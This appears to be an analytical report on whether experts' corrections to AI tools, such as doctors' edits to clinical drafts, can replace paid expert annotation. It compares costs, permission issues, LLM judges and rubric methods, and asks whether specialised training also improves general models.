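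### How much each example has to teach

A cheap example can still be poor value if it hardly improves the model. Let g be the average improvement from one example. Paid labels give more improvement per dollar if:

g(label) / $154 > g(correction) / $5.45

The break-even ratio is 154 / 5.45, so a label has to improve the model as much as about 28 corrections to be equally good value. At Mercor's November average of $90 an hour, with the cost of a correction unchanged, the ratio falls to about 23. With only 1,000 sessions and the full audit, a label is better value if it improves the model just over a third as much as a correction.

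Paid work may compete better than it appears to at a ratio of 28, because many corrections repeat the same lesson. If thousands of doctors add the date of the next blood test, the model may learn the habit from the first few hundred. Suppose only 2,000 of the 22,000 usable corrections teach it something new. Each of those then costs $60, and the ratio falls to 2.6.

A small number of paid judgements can also influence a large amount of training, as the 100 or so graded queries behind Bansal and colleagues' criteria did. Paid labels can even make the corrections more valuable, since the audit consists of paid labels. In the large example, the audit accounts for five-sixths of what the developer spends on the corrections.

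A correction can also have negative value. The models that Jeong and colleagues trained on unfiltered edits became less accurate. A developer that skipped the filter and the audit would pay less per example but get a worse model, so the cost per example would be misleading.

The price of a paid task can be just as misleading, because it leaves out the computing needed to use the task. Mechanize, which sells tasks for reinforcement learning, estimates that using a task in one training run costs $480 if the model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens. Using the task in five runs costs $2,400.

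On these figures, a $200 task costs $2,600 to buy and use, and a $2,000 task costs $4,400, only 1.7 times as much. If every expensive task works, the cheap ones are better value only if more than 59% of them work equally well. Mechanize has an interest in persuading customers to pay for quality, and its figure of 500,000 tokens assumes that attempts will get longer in the near future. Shorter attempts would make the purchase price a larger share of the total.

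Imitating a signed discharge summary needs much less computing because it doesn't require 64 attempts. The ratio of 28 doesn't include this additional advantage of corrections.

Paid tasks also lose value as the model improves. People interviewed by Barber and Denain want the model to succeed at least occasionally, for example once in 64 or 128 attempts. One said that a developer might discard a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. A task that is useful for a year can therefore justify a much higher price than one the next model will solve easily. Corrections also become less useful over time, but experts who use a tool daily keep making new ones.

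The improvement ratio has to come from experiments. We can't calculate it from the results of Jeong et al. or Misra et al., because they trained on simulated edits and didn't compare them with labels bought for the same money.

A developer with both kinds of data could measure the ratio directly. In the large example, $120,000 buys either 22,000 usable corrections or about 780 labels. The developer would train one copy of a model on each set and test both copies on cases in neither set. It would need to repeat the comparison at several budgets, because the first 1,000 corrections may improve the model much more than the last 1,000. It should also test common and rare cases separately, since an average could hide a large difference between them.

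### The time that developers don't pay for

The $5.45 excludes the doctors' time. If each of the 40,000 edited sessions takes three minutes to correct, the corrections take 2,000 hours. At $111 an hour, that time is worth $222,000, nearly twice what the developer spends. Including it raises the cost of a usable correction to about $15.50 and lowers the break-even ratio to about 10.

The doctor would spend some of this time anyway, because she has to make the summary accurate for her patient whether or not anyone trains on it. Starting from the draft may also be faster than writing her own. But if the tool makes so many mistakes that she would have been faster without it, either her employer pays for the extra time that goes into the developer's data, or she spends her own evening on it.

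The cost of requesting additional feedback is easier to calculate. At the same rate, each 38-second rating form in the California trial cost $1.17 in physician time. That is a small amount, but the physician gets no immediate benefit from filling in the form.

Permission may also become more expensive. Sacra expects banks, consulting firms and law firms to refuse to share their workflow data directly with AI laboratories that could automate their business. Mercor now offers to help companies sell such data. If a hospital charged $5 for each of the 100,000 sessions, the developer's cost would rise from $5.45 to about $28 per usable correction, and the break-even ratio would fall to 5.5. The doctors who made the corrections would receive a share of the money only if the hospital chose to give them one.

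## Whether experts' corrections can replace paid annotation

A developer with a widely used tool may already receive, in its users' corrections, much of what it buys from vendors. The argument that it could stop buying has five premises:

1. Experts already correct AI tools' output on a large scale.
2. Their corrections contain the same knowledge as paid annotation.
3. Developers can extract that knowledge reliably.
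4. Developers have permission to train on it.
5. It costs less than paid annotation for the same improvement in the model.

All five conditions have to be true of the same task. A million corrections to routine notes don't help with a rare disease, and a law firm's excellent corrections are no use to a developer if the firm forbids training on them.

The premise about scale is the safest. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* cites a 2026 survey in which 72% of US doctors said they use AI in clinical practice, up from 48% a year earlier. Using AI isn't the same as correcting it, but experts clearly make large numbers of corrections to clinical notes and code. There is less evidence of this in law firms and laboratories.

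Corrections contain only part of the knowledge that paid annotation can capture. They record wording and local requirements well, but they usually omit the expert's reasons and always omit the faults she missed. HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions that OpenAI released in 2026, gives a rough idea of how much finished text leaves out. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access wrote answers that scored 43.7 out of 100 on physicians' rubrics, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, so a model that imitated these doctors perfectly would score lower than GPT-5.4. Some of the doctors' lost points probably reflect disagreement between physicians, and OpenAI favoured hard questions. But doctors evidently list more when asked what a good answer needs than they include when they write one.

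Reliably extracting training data from experts' corrections is promising but unproven. In an experiment by Jeong and colleagues, filtering removed most of the harm, but a model had simulated the edits.

AI companies often lack permission to train on the corrections that would be most valuable. ChatGPT for Clinicians is free to verified physicians, pharmacists and some other clinicians in the United States, so OpenAI knows that a correction made there comes from a professional. But OpenAI says it won't train on those conversations.

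The premise about cost is plausible for common tasks, but it still needs an experiment to confirm it.

The argument therefore fails as a general claim. It may still hold for some of the things developers use experts for.

### Six uses of expert judgement

A new tool can't start from corrections, because a doctor can't correct a draft that the tool hasn't written yet. The developer can begin with a general model and papers or records that already contain experts' judgement. If the result is still too poor for people to use, the developer has to pay experts to improve it.

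For common tasks, corrections can replace most paid annotation if the developer has permission to use them and filters them. Thousands of doctors will correct the same frequent faults. The developer still has to pay experts to look for faults that doctors rarely notice.

Rare or dangerous cases need paid experts. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tested it in 6,924 conversations during their everyday work and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. If each conversation contained one response, about 28 failed that standard, spread across all of medicine. Doctors who looked for weaknesses supplied about a third of the 525 cases in HealthBench Professional, or roughly 175. A developer also shouldn't wait for a dangerous answer to reach a patient in order to collect the correction. Usage logs can still reveal an unexpected failure, which experts can then turn into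 many similar cases.

Paid experts are also necessary for tasks that users don't yet attempt. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a simulated customer-support company built by the vendor Surge AI. Leading models completed fewer than 35% of its tasks when they had to meet every criterion in the experts' rubrics. Few managers would let an agent that fails this often serve real customers, so a usage log would contain little of this work. The log may contain requests that users tried once and gave up on, which would be good tasks to commission from paid experts.

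Usage logs can supply realistic requests for a trusted test, but the test still needs paid experts because signed drafts make poor answer keys. The test also has to be large. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, evaluated a medical system made by their employer on HealthBench Professional. One version appeared to gain 3.4 points on 50 cases but lost 2.5 points on all 525. Someone who understands the work also has to notice problems in how the test is run. In the same study, 115 of the cases contain a follow-up question, and the system lost 5 to 6 points when the testing software passed on only the user's last message, because it didn't have the earlier messages that the question referred to.

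Finally, the developer needs a small number of paid experts to check the filter. If it wrongly discards a kind of edit, collecting more edits of that kind won't reveal the mistake. Jeong and colleagues had nurse practitioners spend 75 hours checking the simulated edits, the filter's labels and the trained models' summaries. To check whether the notes supported the edits, they relied on clinicians' annotations from an earlier dataset. Even this standard is uncertain, because those clinicians had agreed unanimously on only 63% of the relevant claims for one model's drafts.

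Corrections are the better source for only one of the six uses. But common tasks probably make up most of what people do with a tool, so the saving could still be large.

### Why laboratories keep buying

The companies with the most users still buy expert work, which is the strongest practical objection to replacing paid annotation with experts' corrections. OpenAI says that millions of clinicians use ChatGPT every week, but it still has physicians review model responses. AI laboratories have also been the main customers of Mercor's fast-growing business.

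This suggests that the corrections these companies can currently use don't meet all their needs at an acceptable cost. It doesn't show that corrections make poor training data, because the companies may be unable to use the best ones, as with ChatGPT for Clinicians.

Demand for tests is another explanation. Even a laboratory with perfect training data would need experts to test whether the training worked, and it would need harder tests as its models improved.

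Some buyers have no usage data. Mercor's newer customers include ordinary companies, and Foody distinguishes between knowing how to do a task and knowing how a particular company does it. A company that hasn't introduced an AI tool has no corrections that could teach a model either kind of knowledge. But these customers are too new to explain most of the past growth.

Habit may also matter. Laboratories already have vendor contracts and staff who know how to use what vendors deliver, whereas a new system for corrections needs engineers, lawyers and a filter. But habit is probably a weak explanation on its own, because the sums are large enough to make someone look for savings.

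Purchases of paid annotation can also grow while corrections replace part of it. For example, a laboratory might buy 100,000 expert judgements one year and need 300,000 the next. If corrections supply half of the 300,000, the laboratory still buys 150,000, which is 50% more than the year before.

A better test would be whether a developer buys less paid annotation in a field where it has permission to train on corrections, many users and quick checks. Software comes closest to such a field. Cursor trains on programmers' behaviour, but it also greatly increased the number of synthetic tasks that programs can check. This suggests that automatic checks may replace more paid annotation in software than corrections do, although Cursor's accounts don't show how much it spends on experts.

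### Paying experts to work on real material

Developers can combine the two sources by taking tasks from real work and paying experts to judge them. HealthBench Professional follows most of this design. OpenAI selected 525 cases from 15,079 conversations between a model and clinicians from 50 countries and 26 specialties. Physicians developed a separate rubric for each case, but The Decoder doesn't say whether OpenAI paid the doctors.

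The test doesn't represent ordinary use, because doctors wrote many of the conversations to expose weaknesses and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest ones by a factor of 3.5. If that means a hard conversation was 3.5 times as likely to be chosen as any other, and a fifth of ordinary conversations are hard, then nearly half of the test conversations are hard. A low score may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model answers everyday questions. To improve everyday answers, a developer could use the same method with randomly chosen requests, if the users agreed.

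*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for an AI scribe made by Canvas Medical, which funded the work and employs some of the researchers. Of the 823 cases, 736 came from real consultations. A clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five drafts by different versions of the scribe, and marked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote a rubric, which an LLM judge applied three times to each of those two drafts. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best draft's lowest score was higher than the worst draft's highest score.

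Clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed a check that catches rubrics that don't express what the clinician meant. Doctors' edits on the ward never get such a check. But the check probably also favours cases where the drafts differ obviously, because a rubric for two nearly equal drafts can fail even when the clinician's judgement was sound. One reviewer complained of having to find a distinction that made no meaningful difference. The accepted set may therefore contain too few of the borderline cases for which expert judgement is most useful.

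Each accepted rubric took 17.7 minutes on average, which costs about $29.50 at $100 an hour. The developer could reuse each rubric on every later version of the scribe.

In another mixed design, experts submit work they have already done. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Handshake AI had asked contractors for real files from past or current jobs. The contractors were to submit documents, spreadsheets, presentations or code with the original request, such as a manager's instruction. OpenAI preferred complex work that had taken a long time. *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the purpose as testing how well AI does real jobs, while Outlook Business also mentions training.

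Such files cover long tasks that usage logs mostly lack, because people don't yet give them to a model. But the files contain no AI draft, so they don't show which mistakes the model would have made. The finished file may also depend on what was said in a meeting or phone call, as a doctor's ungrounded edit does.

Confidentiality is the larger problem. OpenAI told contractors to remove private and proprietary information and gave them a tool to help. Storyboard18 reports that legal experts see a serious intellectual-property risk, because the contractors have to recognise what is confidential. A former employee may not know that a price or a supplier's name is still secret. Even if she removes every confidential detail, her old employer may own the document, and her contract with a vendor can't give away the employer's rights.

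A company can avoid some of these problems by training a model on its own staff's corrections. The corrections don't have to leave the company, and many personal edits become useful. If every lawyer in a firm changes a clause to the firm's preferred wording, the developer of a general-purpose model should discard the change, but the firm wants its own model to learn it. Jeong and colleagues suggest using personal edits to adapt models to local settings, but didn't test this. According to daily.dev, Cursor plans to develop models specialised for individual organisations. GitHub similarly trained on Microsoft employees' work, but used the result to improve a product for everyone.

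A medium-sized firm could collect enough data for its most common work. If 50 lawyers each work on five AI drafts a week, the firm reaches 3,000 sessions in 12 weeks, about where corrections became cheaper than labels in the earlier cost example. If the work is split evenly among ten practice areas and each needs its own audit, an area would take more than two years to reach 3,000 sessions. The model would also learn the firm's bad habits, because nobody outside the firm sees the edits. A few paid outside experts could check for those habits.

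### LLM judges and automatic checks

Developers might need less of both experts' corrections and paid annotation if models could judge answers as well as experts do. The evidence that models can do this is stronger for applying criteria than for writing them, and it varies between tasks.

*RECITE* (2026) compared an LLM judge with ten experts on revised eligibility criteria for clinical trials. For ratings from 0 to 4, agreement between the judge and the experts was 0.69, using a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. Agreement between the experts ranged from 0.53 to 0.82, so the judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. But kappa fell to 0.29 on the yes-or-no question of whether a revision was acceptable, which is what a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to use a draft.

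In German tax law, *SteuerLLM* (2026) found a strong rank correlation of 0.72 between a judge's scores and human graders' average scores on 59 statements, although the graders often disagreed. Averaging cancels out individual quirks but keeps any mistake that most graders share. A close match is therefore good evidence that the judge reflects the profession's opinion, but weaker evidence that the opinion is right.

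The judge can agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, while the judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. If each expert independently picks the better report 70% of the time, two experts will agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, and a perfect judge will agree with an expert in 70%. Under these assumptions, the judge's 68% is close to the best possible. But with only ten pairs, the true figure could be from 54% to 80%. The experts also assessed finished reports, so their agreement doesn't show which research would succeed.

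Other results are less favourable. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that models often came close to human markers on structured questions. Where markers relied on an overall impression and disagreed with each other, a model could reproduce their usual spread of marks without distinguishing strong work from weak. A developer who checked only the average and range of the model's marks would think it worked.

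*BenGER* (2026) reports the most worrying result for training. It formally tested whether a judge could replace a human reviewer of solutions to German legal problems, with a pass mark of 0.5. When checked against one expert, the main judge scored 0.60 on solutions written by people and 0 on solutions written by models. The score of 0 is the relevant one for reinforcement learning, where a judge grades only solutions written by models. The expert did not grade blind, which may have affected the expert's marks, so other researchers should repeat the comparison with several experts who grade blind.

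The choice of judge also affects the score. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. That 3.2-point difference is almost as large as the system's 3.7-point lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians.

Writing the criteria is harder to automate. Shah and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write a rubric for each case for about $0.02, less than a thousandth of the cost of a clinician's. They then compared how the rubrics ranked ten drafts for the same consultation. For the first version of the scribe, two clinicians' rubrics put about 78% of pairs of drafts in the same order, excluding ties, compared with about 70% for a clinician's rubric and o3's. For the last version, both figures were 71%.

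Most of this convergence occurred because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less. Shah and colleagues explain that the drafts had improved, leaving smaller differences to rank. They also attribute the convergence to better rubrics from the model, but o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so the small rise in its agreement presumably came from changes in the drafts or the scoring. An LLM judge applied all the rubrics, which may have produced more agreement than human graders would have. The task also favoured o3 because the transcript and patient record contained most of the facts it needed.

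*RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics written by models without examples shared little wording with human ones and were only moderately similar in meaning. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) describe a better method in *Rubricon*, in which a model drafts five rubrics, adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. The resulting scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% better than the scores from the best competing automatic method did. Training on the rubrics also gave a 4.5% better result on HealthBench than training on a competing method's. The researchers still call expert rubrics the gold standard. They work for Handshake AI, which sells expert data but could also save money by automating its production.

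Their method removes a criterion if a weaker model's answers meet it clearly more often than a stronger model's answers do. This makes sense when the stronger model gives better answers. But if a newer model flatters users more than an older one, the method could remove a criterion against flattery. An expert would know that the flattery was a fault in the newer model's answers.

Experts can review candidate rubric criteria, machine-written or otherwise, instead of writing them from scratch. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts voted on each candidate and suggested changes, and the researchers kept only the candidates that at least two experts voted to keep. Reviewing candidates should take less time than writing every rubric, though reviewers may find it easier to reject a bad criterion than to notice that an important one is missing.

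Programs can take over another part of the work. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, a test with 100 cases and 670 checkpoints in which agents work with electronic health records. At some checkpoints, a program checks what the agent changed in the record. At others, the agent's reasoning and documentation are graded with rubrics. A program can confirm that the agent ordered a potassium test, but someone first had to decide that the patient needed one.

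LLM judges and programs can therefore greatly reduce the expert hours that developers buy, because they can apply an expert's criteria many times. They can also search signed drafts for faults that nobody corrected. But developers still need experts to check whether a judge works on each new kind of task, and nearly all of these studies used experts for this.

### Whether a specialised tool also improves general models

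Experts' corrections to a research tool's output may improve only that tool, or they may also make a general model more capable. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to speed up one field of research without advancing AI in general.

The result depends partly on where the developer stores the correction. If a biologist's correction becomes a written instruction for the tool, the underlying model doesn't change. If the developer trains a separate copy of the model, only that copy changes. Jeong and colleagues did this by training a small set of additional weights for each model. If the developer adds the corrections to a general model's training data, every user of that model may benefit.

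Cursor shows how easily the last two can follow each other. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 builds on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Cursor's training changed only its own copy of that model. But the training data for Grok 4.5, a general-purpose model, included trillions of tokens from Cursor. A log collected for a specialised tool can improve a general model whenever the log's owner decides to use it that way.

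Even a separate copy may improve at more than its intended task. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports that a model got better at software engineering after training on 363 tasks such as editing spreadsheets and arranging calendars, none of which involved software engineering. Successful attempts usually took 30 to 40 steps, so the model could practise keeping track of a long task, which programming also requires.

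*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* found a similar effect. Training in the simulated company raised a model's completion rate on new tasks there from 25.4% to 36.8%, and the model improved by 4.5% to 7.4% on three outside tests. The largest gain was on a test of retail customer service, which is close to the training task. Surge AI also has an interest in showing that its simulations teach broad skills. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), scores in mathematics, code editing and several other areas stayed stable or rose slightly after reinforcement learning for one kind of application.

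Skills learned in one domain may not transfer to others, and specialised training can weaken other abilities, as the title of *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) suggests. The paper tested agents outside the domain they were trained in and looked for the kinds of training that best preserved their abilities there.

All four studies used constructed tasks or simulated environments, so we can only infer from them what experts' corrections would do. A correction that supplies a narrow fact, such as how long a certain cell line needs to grow, probably helps little elsewhere, but one that teaches the model to check for a missing control before drawing a conclusion could help in medicine, economics and machine learning. The corrections that would most improve a tool's research ability are therefore also the most likely to improve its general ability.

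Specialising a tool therefore does little to prevent it from advancing general capabilities. A developer that wants stronger protection could store corrections as instructions instead of training on them, and promise in its contracts not to share the correction log with anyone who trains general models. If it does train on the corrections, it could test the model on unrelated tasks before and after. Storing corrections as instructions would probably make the tool improve more slowly, especially at long experiments whose planning is hard to reduce to rules.
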